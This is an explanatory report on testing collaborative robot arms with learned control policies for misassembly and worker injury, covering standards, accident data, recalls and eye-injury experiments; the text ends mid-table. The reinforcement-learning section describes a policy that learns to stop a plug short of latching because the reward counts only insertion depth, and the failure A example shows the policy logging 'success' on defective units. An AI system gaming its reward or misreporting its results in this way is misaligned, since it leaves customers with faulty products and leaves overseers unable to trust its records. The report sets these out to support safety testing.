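# How collaborative robots misassemble parts or injure workers, and how to test for it before deployment

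## Collaborative robots, learned behaviour and two example failures

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot arm used where people may share its workspace during production. Factories use cobots for jobs like lifting heavy parts and tightening screws. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, cites a 2024 survey in which 10% of respondents in industry reported cobots at their workplace. Most cobots collaborate very little with people and instead work beside them on separate jobs or take turns with them. There is often no fence between them, so a wrong movement by the robot can hit someone.

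A collaborative robot arm can injure a worker or misassemble a product. In a misassembly, a part is missing, wrong, misplaced, damaged or not fully fastened when the robot's task ends. Both failures are harder to foresee when a learned policy controls the arm, because its movements aren't written down anywhere that people can look them up. A learned policy is a trained model that turns camera images, forces and joint positions into robot movements.

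### Why the arm alone is never "collaborative"

The word "cobot" suggests a property of the arm. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, uses it that way, for a robot with force-limiting functions that is built to work beside people. ISO, the international standards organisation, avoids the word. Only an application can be collaborative under its *Robotics* (2025), the second part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. An application is the robot together with its tool, workpieces, task program and surrounding equipment. It is collaborative if the robot and operator are inside the same safeguarded space for at least part of the robot's sequence. ISO (2025) also avoids the word in Part 1, which covers the bare arm, and adds that the protection can be in the robot, in a separate device or in both. *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety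 Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025) reports that the American edition now uses "collaborative application" where people used to write "cobot".

An arm's danger depends partly on its tool and workpiece. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes Class I, the weakest class of arm in the new standard. At full capability, with no safety function limiting it, a Class I arm has at most 10 kg of moving mass, 250 mm/s of speed and 50 N of force. ISO pairs the 50 N with a contact area of 0.5 cm², which gives a pressure of at most 100 N/cm². If the arm carries a screwdriver with a flat tip 6 mm across, the contact area is 0.28 cm², so the same 50 N produces about 177 N/cm². A burr on the tip would produce far more. ISO illustrates the effect of the workpiece by contrasting a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues.

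The screwdriver tip is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, which here is injury. Risk combines the severity of that harm with its probability. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, divides the probability into how long and how often people are exposed, how likely a hazardous event is, and how well a person could avoid or limit the harm. The risk from the tip is therefore much lower in an empty hall than 10 cm from someone's face, although the hazard is the same.

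### How a cell protects the people near it

EU-OSHA describes four protective methods. In a *monitored stop* (the current standard calls it monitored standstill), the arm halts when a person enters the shared space and resumes when they leave. While the arm is stopped, its motors stay powered, the control system checks that it stays still, and the person can fit a part by hand. Ferraro and colleagues point out that the 2025 standard no longer counts this as a collaborative capability, which seems fair, since the person and robot never move at the same time.

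In *hand guiding*, the operator steers the arm using a device that has its own emergency stop. The arm makes no movements of its own and halts when the operator lets go.

*Speed and separation monitoring* lets the robot and the worker move freely as long as they stay apart. Laser scanners, depth cameras or radar track the worker. The control system calculates the minimum distance from both speeds, the reaction and braking times and the measurement error, and stops the arm if the gap gets smaller than that.

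*Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps its force and pressure under set limits. Sensors on or in the arm detect the touch, and the arm stops and may back away. EU-OSHA calls for soft surfaces and no sharp edges, a condition that is hard to meet when the robot uses a screwdriver. Because in most cases only contact triggers the stop, EU-OSHA also says the robot's movements should be "logical and predictable for the operator", which is hard to achieve with a learned policy.

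### Safety functions and performance levels

All of these methods depend on safety functions, which are functions whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. A typical example is a monitored speed limit. Dedicated electronics compare the measured tool speed with a set maximum and stop the arm if the speed exceeds it, regardless of commands from the rest of the control system.

A performance level grades how reliably such a function works, from a (least reliable) to e (most reliable). Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when needed. IFA gives the ranges, and the last column below converts them into years of continuous operation.

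| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to under 0.0001 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 0.000003 to under 0.00001 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 0.000001 to under 0.000003 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to under 0.000001 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to under 0.0000001 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives level d as ISO's default for the protective stop and for the reduced-speed function, which holds the arm to 250 mm/s or less. The emergency stop needs only level c. A designer can depart from these defaults only after a more thorough risk assessment.

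Ferraro and colleagues explain that the safety functions built into most robot arms must reach level d. The maker can meet this requirement with hardware that keeps working after any single fault, or by showing fewer than 0.000000443 dangerous failures per hour, about one in 258 years. Class I arms, which are light and slow, need only reach level b. If the integrator, the firm that builds the finished cell, chooses one as a precaution, its built-in safety functions may still be too unreliable for a dangerous tool, and the integrator then has to add better external ones.

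IFA describes a decision tree for choosing the level for a particular function, based on whether the likely injury is reversible, whether people are exposed often (more than once every 15 minutes, as a rule of thumb), and whether a person could realistically get out of the way. For an irreversible injury, the level is e if exposure is frequent and escape is unrealistic, and d if only one of those is true.

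Performance levels don't measure whether the engineers picked the right safety function. IFA warns that excellent failure rates are useless if the design overlooked something basic. A level d speed limit will hold a screwdriver under 250 mm/s for a century or more on average, but it won't stop the screwdriver from moving towards someone's eye. Performance levels don't assess the learned policy either. They come from a separate standard, ISO 13849-1, and DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) notes that the standard's software section has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. An integrator therefore has little choice but to put the safety functions around the policy and assume that the policy can command anything.

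### How a robot learns to assemble

In *imitation learning*, a person steers the robot arm through the task many times while a computer records the camera and sensor readings at each moment (*o*) and the movement the person made (*a*). Training then adjusts the policy π until its output π(*o*) is close to *a*, for instance by minimising the average of (π(*o*) − *a*)² over all the recordings. This basic version is called behaviour cloning.

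A well-known weakness of learning from demonstrations is that a small error takes the arm to a position no demonstration covered, where the copied behaviour is worse and the next error is larger. One remedy is dataset aggregation, in which the learned policy controls the arm, an expert supplies the correct movement for the situations it got into, and the policy is retrained with those examples added to the data. *Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative and Industrial Robotics*, a 2026 review by Burn, Short and colleagues, still lists unfamiliar task variants and contact conditions among the main limits of learning from demonstrations.

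A newer kind of imitation learning, the diffusion policy, produces a whole stretch of movement at once. It starts from random numbers and removes the noise step by step until a smooth path remains. This helps when there are several good ways to do a job. If half the demonstrators went left around a cable and half went right, averaging their paths would send the arm into the cable, whereas a diffusion policy settles on one side. However, a different random start can produce a different path from the same camera image.

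*Reinforcement learning* uses a score instead of demonstrations. The arm, or more often a simulation of it, tries movements, a computer calculates a reward *r* at each step, and training shifts the policy towards movements that earn more. Training maximises the expected value of the sum of γᵗ*r*ₜ over the steps *t*, where γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learned behaviour therefore depends on what earns the reward. Suppose an engineer wants a plug to latch but has no sensor in the latch, and so rewards insertion depth. A plug that stops half a millimetre short of latching earns nearly the full reward, so training can produce a policy that consistently stops there.

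A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Google's RT-2 is an early and much-cited example. Developers first train such a model on very large collections of images, text and robot recordings. The integrator can then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a much smaller set of demonstrations from the actual cell, usually with the same copying objective as in imitation learning. This appeals to integrators because the model can already recognise plugs and screws to some extent, but most of the data that shapes its behaviour comes from places they have never seen.

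How much of this runs in factories in 2026 is uncertain. EU-OSHA says only that some cobots rely on deterministic programming while others increasingly use machine learning and computer vision, and the 10% figure above covers both. Burn and colleagues rate conventional programmed robots as ready for industrial deployment and call the industrial orientation of image-to-movement policies "limited". They regard imitation learning as the attractive option for structured tasks, partly because it needs less data than trial and error on real hardware. They find models with a language component hard to validate for direct control of anything safety-critical, so they expect such models to be used first for planning and supervision. They assessed the research literature and did not count installed machines, but their assessment suggests that programmed motion remains the norm, that imitation learning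 is the learned method closest to factory use, and that direct control by a vision-language-action model is further off.

### What changes for a tester

A tester can check a programmed arm by executing its task program and confirming the robot's path and the result of the process. ISO defined this as "program verification" in a 2020 draft of Part 1. The tester can learn a lot from one careful run, because later runs will follow nearly the same path. The tester can also read the program. If no line sends the tool above the edge of the fixture, the tool should not go there.

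A learned policy removes most of that. Its path depends on the light, the angle of the plug in the gripper and whatever else is in the camera image, possibly including the worker's sleeve, so a good run is evidence about only one path. If a dangerous swing occurs once in 1,000 cycles, a batch of 100 test runs would miss it nine times out of ten, and a cell that makes 1,000 units a day would produce it about once a day.

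Reading the code does not help either, because the file that controls the movement holds millions or billions of numbers, with no line labelled "retry" and no stated maximum height for the tool.

If the arm struggles with tilted plugs, the natural fix is to record more demonstrations with tilted plugs and retrain the policy. But the policy uses the same learned numbers in every situation, so retraining can also change how the arm approaches a straight plug, which it used to handle well. In a written program, by contrast, an engineer can change one branch and show that the others are unchanged. Test results for a learned policy apply only to the version tested, and new tests are needed to show how far they hold for the next version.

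### The example cell and its two failures

The following cell and both of its failures are invented. The cell is a plausible small workstation, with fixed numbers so that different kinds of evidence can be applied to the same case.

A robot arm controlled by a learned policy seats an electrical plug in a housing and then drives four screws. The cell makes 1,000 units a day. The arm's wrist carries a gripper and, next to it, a screwdriver with a flat tip 6 mm across. A monitored speed limit at level d keeps the tool at or below 250 mm/s. The effective mass is 4 kg, so a person it hit would feel the arm and tool as a single 4 kg lump. A worker stands at the cell, loads housings and takes away finished units. The cell has no fence and relies on power and force limiting.

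**Failure A** is a badly seated plug. The gripper pushes the plug in until it meets resistance, but stops just before the latch clicks. Latched and unlatched plugs look the same from the camera's angle and produce about the same rise in force, so the policy outputs "success" and the arm goes on to the screws. If a later inspection camera also passes the unit, the misassembly becomes an escaped defect, and the plug works loose months later when the customer has the product.

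**Failure B** is the eye injury. This time the plug jams, and the arm pauses for two seconds with the plug half in. The worker thinks it is stuck and bends down to look. The policy then commands another attempt. The arm backs out and swings round to approach from a new angle, and the screwdriver, which moves with the gripper, hits the worker's eye.

Nothing broke in failure B. The speed limit worked, and the tool never exceeded 250 mm/s. The force limiting also worked, but it triggers only on contact, and the contact was with the worker's eye. The pause was dangerous because it looked to the worker like a monitored stop, when no safety function was holding the arm still. The policy happened to output no movement for two seconds.

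The two failures are also connected. Once customers start returning unlatched plugs, a supervisor will sensibly ask the worker to check the latches, which brings the worker's face down to the tool many times a day. The obvious fix for failure A, a policy that retries more often, adds to the danger because it will make more unexpected movements as well as seat more plugs.

The decision tree for performance levels accounts for this. An eye injury may well be irreversible, and at 250 mm/s the tip covers 10 cm in 0.4 seconds, so the worker has little chance of dodging it. If the arm jams on one plug in 1,000, the worker leans in about once a day, exposure counts as seldom, and the tree gives level d, which the speed limit meets. If a retrained policy jams on one plug in ten and the cell runs round the clock, the worker leans in about every 14 minutes. Exposure then counts as frequent, and the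 tree gives level e, which the speed limit does not meet, even though it is as reliable as it was before the retraining.

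## What accident reports, recalls and factory records show

Public accident records are good evidence that people get hurt while dealing with a robot that has stopped or jammed, which is how failure B starts. They are poor evidence about cobots, contain nothing about learned policies, and barely cover eye injuries. There are even fewer public records of misassembly, because a defect usually becomes public only after the product has left the factory and someone judges it dangerous enough for a recall.

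### Four collections of robot accidents

US employers must report to OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, any work injury that leads to hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, searched these reports for 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents, 54 with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones. Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, list the body parts injured in the stationary-robot accidents. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 robot-related deaths in a national census of fatal work injuries.

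Minor injuries are easier to find in insurance data. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,399 claims from a keyword search. Three reviewers read each one and found that 1,076 involved a robot. In 85% of those, the worker missed no more than a week of work. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) collected 369 accidents from Korean government statistics and investigation reports.

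| Records | Cases | Injuries | Task under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and colleagues: severe injuries, US, 2015–2022 | 77 | Stationary robots: 32 to fingers and hands, 19 to head, torso and pelvis, 13 to arms, legs and feet. Mobile robots: mainly leg and foot fractures | Maintenance and adjustment recur |
| Layne: deaths, US, 1992–2017 | 41 | No breakdown by body part | Maintenance in at least 24 |
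| Suresh and colleagues: compensation claims, Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 328 open wounds, 304 contusions, 23 foreign bodies in the eye | No breakdown by task; robot powered in 522, unpowered in 202, unclear in 352 |
| Lee and colleagues: accidents, Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 | 113 to hands and fingers, 90 to head and face, 83 to neck, shoulder and chest | Operation 46%, maintenance 43%, installation or preparation 11% |

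### Stopped robots that start moving again

The maintenance deaths are the closest match to failure B. Layne could identify the task in 17 of the 24, and in 12 of those the worker was unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one earlier investigation he describes, a worker was on top of a robot at an injection moulding machine, looking for tools, when the machine started its next cycle. In another, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed the worker. The true share of maintenance deaths may well be higher than 24 in 41, because the early case descriptions were short. Maintenance comes up in 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and in 73% of the later ones.

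The Korean data show slightly more accidents in operation than in maintenance, but Lee and colleagues' examples of "operation" are workers removing foreign material without properly stopping the robot, checking whether products are in order, and taking emergency measures when the robot suddenly moves. An accident to a worker leaning in to look at a half-seated plug would also count as operation.

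For ordinary industrial robots, Layne recommends keeping people out of the fenced area and, for any non-routine job, shutting the power off completely and locking the switch. This doesn't transfer well to the unfenced example cell, where a worker who only wants to glance at a jammed plug won't lock out the power first, especially if jams are frequent.

The way investigators classify causes is also a problem. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour, including 148 to "access to dangerous places or parts". If an investigator applied that label to failure B, the entry would correctly record that the worker leaned in but leave out the policy that paused and then moved, which is the part the integrator could have changed.

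### Eyes and faces

None of the four studies counts eye injuries from a robot's tool. The closest match is the 23 Ohio diagnoses of a foreign body in the eye, about 2% of the claims. A foreign body is typically a chip or a speck of dust, and welding was the most common occupation among the claimants, so most of these cases probably had little to do with a moving arm. If a screwdriver hit someone's eye, the injury could just as easily be recorded as an open wound or contusion, categories that cover the whole body.

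The OSHA reports should include a screwdriver strike that destroys an eye, since employers have to report the loss of an eye. They would not include an injury that a clinic treats the same day, even if the worker's sight never fully recovers. The published breakdown of the OSHA reports also groups the head with the torso and pelvis, and the Korean breakdown combines the head and face.

The records do show that workers' faces come within reach of moving robots. Head and face injuries account for 24% of the Korean accidents, second to hands and fingers at 31%. An integrator who considers only the worker's hands, because the hands load the housings, would therefore ignore a large share of real accidents. Laboratory experiments are needed to determine how much force an eye can take.

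### Cobots and learned policies in the records

Suresh and colleagues coded 815 of the 1,076 Ohio claims, or 75.7%, as "collaborative". The reviewers used this label for claims that involved a collaborative application, such as assembly, material handling, inspection or welding. They had only one to three sentences of description per claim and did not know which arm was involved, so the data don't show that cobots caused three quarters of robot injuries. In 150 of the 1,076 claims, the robot was in a cage.

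The dates also make it unlikely that most of the 815 involved cobots. Claims were more common in the early years, with those from manufacturing falling from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but Suresh and colleagues date the first safety standards for collaborative arms to 2012 and 2016. Cobots were still only about 3% of robot sales when *Working safely with collaborative robots* (Amin, Cockburn and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the field for an Australian state regulator. Layne's impression was that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. The number of cobot injuries in these collections is therefore unknown but probably small.

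None of the studies has a category for robots that run learned policies. Given the years the studies cover, they probably include almost no cases involving such robots. Few factories used these robots at the time, so we can't infer from a low number of cases whether they are safe.

Hamrikova and colleagues describe one accident with what they call a collaborative application. At a chess tournament in Moscow, a robot arm broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The supplier said that the arm had power and force limiting and should have stopped on contact. Hamrikova and colleagues blame the integration, which used a rigid gripper and no sensors to detect a person, and a risk assessment that did not allow for a child moving unpredictably. The example cell has similar weaknesses, with a hard screwdriver instead of a hard gripper.

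### No rates and no near misses

All of these counts are probably too low. Ohio's state insurance leaves out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. This omission matters because large firms use a lot of robots, and at least 29 of the 41 deaths Layne counted happened at employers with more than 100 staff. Suresh and colleagues add that some workers don't file claims because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system.

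Researchers also have to find robot cases by searching short accident descriptions for words like "robot" or "cobot", so they miss any accident where the person filling in the form wrote "machine" instead. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* describes the same keyword method in Washington State and calls for a standard classification of robot injuries.

"Robot-related" claims cover more than robots hitting people. In Ohio, 222 of the claims were for overexertion and similar strains, for instance from lifting parts into a robot cell, and another 114 were for falls, slips and trips. An integrator who wants to know how often a moving arm injures someone would have to exclude most of these.

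Even a perfect count would not give a rate, because nobody has recorded how many hours the robots ran with people nearby. Ohio's claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, but Suresh and colleagues had no reliable employee numbers and could not calculate rates. They suggest that better safety standards may have contributed to the fall, which is plausible, but it could also reflect fewer people working near robots. There is therefore no published rate of eye injuries per cobot hour to use as a starting point for the example cell.

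Insurance and hospital data also leave out near misses. Suppose a worker leans in once a day, the arm swings round during one lean in 100, and the screwdriver misses the worker's face nine times out of ten. Over 1,000 working days there would be ten dangerous swings and one injury. The insurance and hospital data would most likely stay empty for the first few years, even though the arm swung dangerously about every 100 days. Only the factory can collect those warnings, and only if someone there logs every time the arm moves while a person is leaning in.

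### What a recall can reveal about misassembly

In 2018, Subaru recalled the Ascent, an SUV, because welding robots had missed some spot welds, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 18V-508* (2018), filed with the US road safety regulator. The missing welds, around the B-pillar (the post between the front and rear doors), could weaken the body in a crash. Subaru's Indiana plant found one such car during a routine sampling inspection on 21 July, traced the fault to improper robot programming and had a corrected program running the next day.

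Subaru used the welding robots' operation records to identify 293 other cars at risk. It estimated that less than 1% of them, or at most two cars, had the defect. It planned to inspect all 293 and to replace and destroy any car with missing welds, since the defect could not be repaired.

IEEE Spectrum's *Coding Error Sends 2019 Subaru Ascents to the Car Crusher* reported that all 293 vehicles lacked welds and would be scrapped, which doesn't match the filing, and that only nine had been sold. Subaru's *Recall Quarterly Report 18V-508* (2019) lists all 293 as "remedied" by October 2018, which for most of them presumably meant passing the inspection.

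These were conventionally programmed industrial robots, not cobots running a learned policy. Subaru blames their programming, and although it doesn't name the type of robot, spot-welding robots on a car body line are normally large fenced machines. The case is still useful for failure A because the robots' own records were enough to narrow the search to 293 vehicles. In the example cell, the policy outputs "success" for both latched and unlatched plugs, so its log would list the defective units as successes. If an unlatched plug turned up after five days, the manufacturer would have to recall or inspect all 5,000 units from those days, unless the cell had also recorded a measurement that differs between latched and unlatched plugs.

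A second Subaru recall is closer to failure A in this respect. Consumer Reports' *Some Subaru Legacy Outback Owners Could Get New Cars After Recall* describes 2,107 cars from 2019 with badly applied welds, after a supplier failed to clean its robotic welders properly. The robots may well have made every weld in their program and still produced bad ones.

Recalls cover only defective products that leave the factory. If Subaru's inspectors had found the missing welds before any car left the plant, Subaru would not have filed a recall. Bad units that an inspection camera rejects or a worker fixes by hand don't appear in recalls either. Manufacturers count these as scrap and rework, but rarely publish the numbers. Recall counts therefore don't measure how often robots misassemble products, or what fraction of those errors leave the factory.

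### Learned robots on production lines

The most prominent production record for humanoids, a new kind of robot with two legs and two arms, comes from the American company Figure AI. Its Figure 02 robots loaded sheet metal parts onto a fixture at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and a conventional six-axis robot then welded them. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that over an 11-month deployment the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. That is about one part every 50 seconds of runtime and three parts per car.

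A total of 1,250 hours is low for 11 months. One robot working ten hours a day, five days a week, would reach it in 25 weeks, and Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that there were two robots. Most of the 11 months therefore cannot have been full-shift production, which fits with Figure AI's description of a testing period before full deployment.

The numbers come from Figure. Assembly Magazine printed the same hours and parts, and BMW Group gives the same number of cars but a duration of ten months. These matching numbers are not independent measurements. BMW's account appears to date from 2026, since it looks back on the 2025 work and quotes Figure's chief executive on continuing in the assembly and logistics hall at Spartanburg, but it adds no new performance data.

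Accuracy matters most for misassembly. According to Assembly Magazine, the robots had targets for cycle time, placement accuracy and human interventions, but Figure's list of highlights has no count of misplaced parts. If 99% of the 90,000 placements were correct, 900 were wrong; if 99.9% were correct, 90 were wrong. An earlier BMW Group release about the first test describes accuracy "measured in millimetres". This may be enough for sheet metal on a fixture, but it is too coarse for a plug that stops half a millimetre short of its latch. The headline figures also don't separate learned movements from programmed ones, so they can't be used as a success rate for a learned policy.

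Figure's former head of product safety sued the company in US federal court in November 2025. According to CNBC, he alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false. The allegations are not evidence about what happened at BMW.

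Even if nobody was hurt at BMW, the record there is too short to confidently rule out frequent injuries. If the robots injured someone once every 417 hours on average, or about once every 52 eight-hour shifts, a run of 1,250 hours would still pass without an injury about one time in 20.

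## Injury experiments and the risk to the eye

Injury experiments measure how much force, pressure or energy a body part can take before it hurts or breaks. They don't apply to failure A, since a badly seated plug hurts nobody at the cell. For failure B, they let an integrator compare the cell's speed, mass and tool with measured injuries before anyone stands next to the arm. This comparison is enough to show that contact between a screwdriver and an eye is unacceptable, but it can't give a reliable probability that the worker would lose the eye. The contact limits that integrators normally use are little help here, because they don't include a limit for the eye.

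### Clamped and free contact

ISO first published its contact limits in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, where it distinguishes two kinds of contact. In *quasi-static contact*, the robot can clamp a body part against something else, for example by trapping a hand between the gripper and the fixture. In *transient contact*, the body part is free and can recoil. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the cobot maker Universal Robots compares transient contact to a bump or knock and says that people can tolerate a lot of it.

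Failure B could be either kind. A worker whose head is free would recoil from the tip, but a worker whose cheek is almost touching the housing could be clamped between the housing and a tool coming from above.

Each body region has a force limit and a pressure limit, and a contact has to stay below both. IBF Solutions explains that the pressure limit matters most for sharp-edged contacts and the force limit for large or padded ones. The table compares limits from two documents by the German accident insurers. The older set is from BGIA (2009), as revised in 2011; BGIA is now called IFA. The newer set is from DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) and contains the values that ISO adopted in 2016.

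| Body region | Clamping force | Pressure, 2011 | Pressure, 2016 | Allowance for free contact, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead and temple | 130 N | 30 N/cm² | 110 to 130 N/cm² | None |
| Face | 65 N | 20 N/cm² | 110 N/cm² | None |
| Chest | 140 N | 45 N/cm² | 120 to 170 N/cm² | Double |
| Hands and fingers | 135 N (2011), 140 N (2016) | 60 N/cm² | 190 to 300 N/cm² | Double |

Dividing the force limit by the pressure limit gives the contact area at which a robot reaches both limits at once. For the face, this area is 0.59 cm², a disc almost 9 mm across. The 6 mm screwdriver tip is smaller, so it reaches the pressure limit first and may press on a cheek with only 31 N instead of 65 N. If only a 1 mm² burr touches the skin, the allowed force falls to 1.1 N, about the weight of a small apple.

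The limits are now in Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, which ISO marks as informative, so they are guidance and not requirements. According to IBF Solutions, the EU listed the standard as harmonised on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows it can presume that the machine meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers. An integrator should take the current values from Annex M, because ISO expected the 2016 values to change in later editions.

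### From pain tests to limits

The 2011 limits came from a literature survey. BGIA intended them to prevent bleeding wounds, fractures and any injury above the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical scale of severity. It called them "orientation values" that later research might change.

The pressure limits did change a lot, and the new limit for the face was 5.5 times as high as the old one. Researchers at the University of Mainz slowly pressed a small angular plunger against 29 points on the bodies of 100 volunteers and recorded when pressure turned into pain. According to DGUV, the limit for each point is the third quartile of the results. If this is the quartile across the volunteers, three out of four of them felt pain at or below the limit.

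The force limits still come from published injury data. IFA evaluated 180 sources to find forces that cause less than a grade 1 injury. The doubling of these limits for free contact comes from two older papers, and DGUV considers it conservative. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes later work with the Fraunhofer research institute IFF to measure limits for blunt and "semi-sharp" impacts directly. Those measurements should better support the doubling, but they may not apply to sharper tools such as screwdrivers.

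The pressure limit for the face comes from a single point, the chewing muscle in the cheek, where researchers pressed a plunger into volunteers until it hurt. No ethics committee would allow that test on the eye, so this method can't produce a limit for it.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) funded a review of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 while it was still a draft. *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots* covers the evidence for the force limits, the methods of testing them, and whether protective equipment is adequate against collisions. The limits are still difficult to interpret. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a critical review, attributes inconsistent risk assessments and potentially underestimated hazards to ambiguities in the standards. In June 2026, HSE started a project with two industry bodies to write practical cobot guidance (*Britain’s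 health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry*, 2026).

### Rules for eyes and sharp tools

The body model behind the limits has three points on the front of the head: the middle of the forehead, the temple and the chewing muscle. The 65 N face limit was therefore not derived for eyes, and an integrator who applies it to them is misusing it.

ISO covers eyes with a written rule instead. According to *ISO/TS 15066, Robots and robotic devices*, a summary of the specification, designers must prevent contact with the skull, forehead, larynx, eyes, ears or face "whenever reasonably practicable" and keep sharp or pointed objects out of the contact area. "Reasonably practicable" leaves some room for argument, since an integrator could claim that a screwdriving cell cannot work without a pointed tool. Nelson Shea raised a similar problem when she asked whether a robot weak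 enough to touch people is still acceptable if it is handling a knife.

DGUV is stricter. It says the eyes and larynx must "under no circumstances" become a point of contact, and that the layout should keep the head out of reach even under foreseeable misuse. ABB's *Product manual* (2021) for one of its cobots similarly recommends designing the application so that the head and neck are never exposed to hazards.

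DGUV also lists situations an integrator should expect, including workers leaning in to watch the process or intervening after a malfunction. Both happen in failure B, so an integrator can't dismiss the worker's behaviour as unforeseeable. DGUV suggests using defensive paths, turning edges away from the operator, keeping large movements far below head height, and restricting the arm's range. An engineer can write the first three into a conventional program. With a learned policy, only the range limit is dependable, because a safety function can enforce it. If a risk remains, DGUV calls for guards, which can be transparent.

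### Sharp tools against hands

Some robotics researchers have started to measure injuries from sharp tools, mostly on substitutes for human hands. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, point out that the standard limits apply to contact areas of at least 1 cm², more than three times the area of the screwdriver tip. They dropped weights ending in a wedge, a pointed corner or a thin sheet 351 times onto pig dew claws and 117 times onto chicken drumsticks, striking each specimen at three points. The weights ranged from 0.5 to 8 kg and the speeds from 0.2 to 2.0 m/s. They then inspected the skin and cut the specimens open to look for damage to muscle and bone.

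They also mounted a Phillips screwdriver on a robot, found an arm posture with a low effective mass of 1.5 kg, and drove the screwdriver into pig claws held against a wooden wall. The example cell's effective mass of 4 kg also depends on posture, so a learned policy that reaches the plug with the elbow in a different position could hit with more than 4 kg at the same speed.

In a second study, *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested glancing blows to a hand that is free to recoil. They used one pendulum to represent the robot and another, with pig feet tied to it, to represent the human arm. They ran 1,080 impacts at 1.0 to 2.0 m/s and angles of 45° and 70°. The probability of injury was 19% at the steeper angle and 11% at the other. They saw no cuts or abrasions below 0.78 J with the pointed corner, 1.10 J with the sheet and 2.68 J with the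 wedge.

In failure B, the moving mass has 0.125 J, about a sixth of the lowest of these thresholds. However, Kirschner and colleagues found that glancing blows allow more than twice the energy of perpendicular ones, so the threshold for a perpendicular blow is lower. They also saw a few cuts at their gentlest settings and want further tests at lower energies. Even so, the blow in failure B would probably leave a mark on a hand but no open wound. The thresholds don't transfer to an eye, whose cornea is only about half a millimetre thick.

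### Experiments on eyes

The experiments closest to failure B come from Nagoya University, where Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2012) studied what happens when a robot's sharp tool reaches a person's eye, in *Basic experiments on collision of sharp mechanical hazards against eye*. In static tests, they varied the point of contact, the angle, and whether the eyelid was open or closed, and found that all three affected the severity. In dynamic tests, they varied the point and angle and accounted for Bell's phenomenon, the upward roll of the eyeball when the eyelid closes.

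If the worker blinks in time, this roll moves the cornea up behind the lid, and the tip presses through the lid onto a different part of the eyeball. A test on a fixed, open eye would miss this, so Ito and colleagues argue that risk estimates need to include people's protective reactions.

People may not react in time, though. In *Characteristics and Individual Differences of Human Actions for Avoiding Harm to Eyes*, Hattori, Yamada and colleagues (2014) suddenly moved a robot's sharp tool toward the eyes of participants facing it and measured how quickly they reacted and how fast they moved away. In the example cell, a tip that starts 5 cm from the eye arrives in 0.2 seconds. People typically need about that long to react to something they see, and the worker isn't expecting the tip to move.

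There is much more data on small flying objects, mainly because of research into airbags, sports and toys. *Literature Review of Eye Injuries and Eye Injury Risk from Blunt Objects* (Alphonse and Kemper, 2013) summarises decades of tests on animal and donated human eyes. In one, foam particles scratched 10% to 75% of the cornea in 8 of 13 pig eyes. In another, researchers fired steel rods at 21 pig eyes with energies of 0.36 to 1.89 J. None of the eyes burst, but 12 were seriously injured, with a dislocated lens, retinal damage or both.

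Alphonse and Kemper also describe a 2005 analysis by Duma and colleagues that pooled eight earlier studies. Mass and speed on their own predicted injury poorly. The best predictor was normalised energy, the kinetic energy divided by the projectile's cross-sectional area, because the same energy does more damage when concentrated on a smaller spot.

Kennedy, Ng and colleagues (2006), in *Risk Functions for Human and Porcine Eye Rupture Based on Projectile Characteristics*, combined 57 published tests with 126 of their own, which used blunt aluminium projectiles, metal pellets, foam and paintballs. They fitted a curve for the probability of rupture at each normalised energy. The risk reached 50% at 35,519 J/m² for human eyes (confidence interval 32,018 to 40,641) and at 71,145 J/m², twice as high, for pig eyes. A tool that leaves a pig's eye intact could therefore still rupture a human one.

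### Failure B in numbers

The kinetic energy of a 4 kg mass at 250 mm/s is ½ × 4 × 0.25² = 0.125 J. The flat tip has an area of 0.0000283 m², so the normalised energy is about 4,400 J/m². The table compares that value with the level at which half of eyes suffer each injury. The last row is from Kennedy and colleagues, and the others are from earlier pooled tests.

| Injury | Energy at 50% risk | Failure B relative to it |
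|---|---|---|
| Scratched cornea | 1,500 J/m² | 2.9 times |
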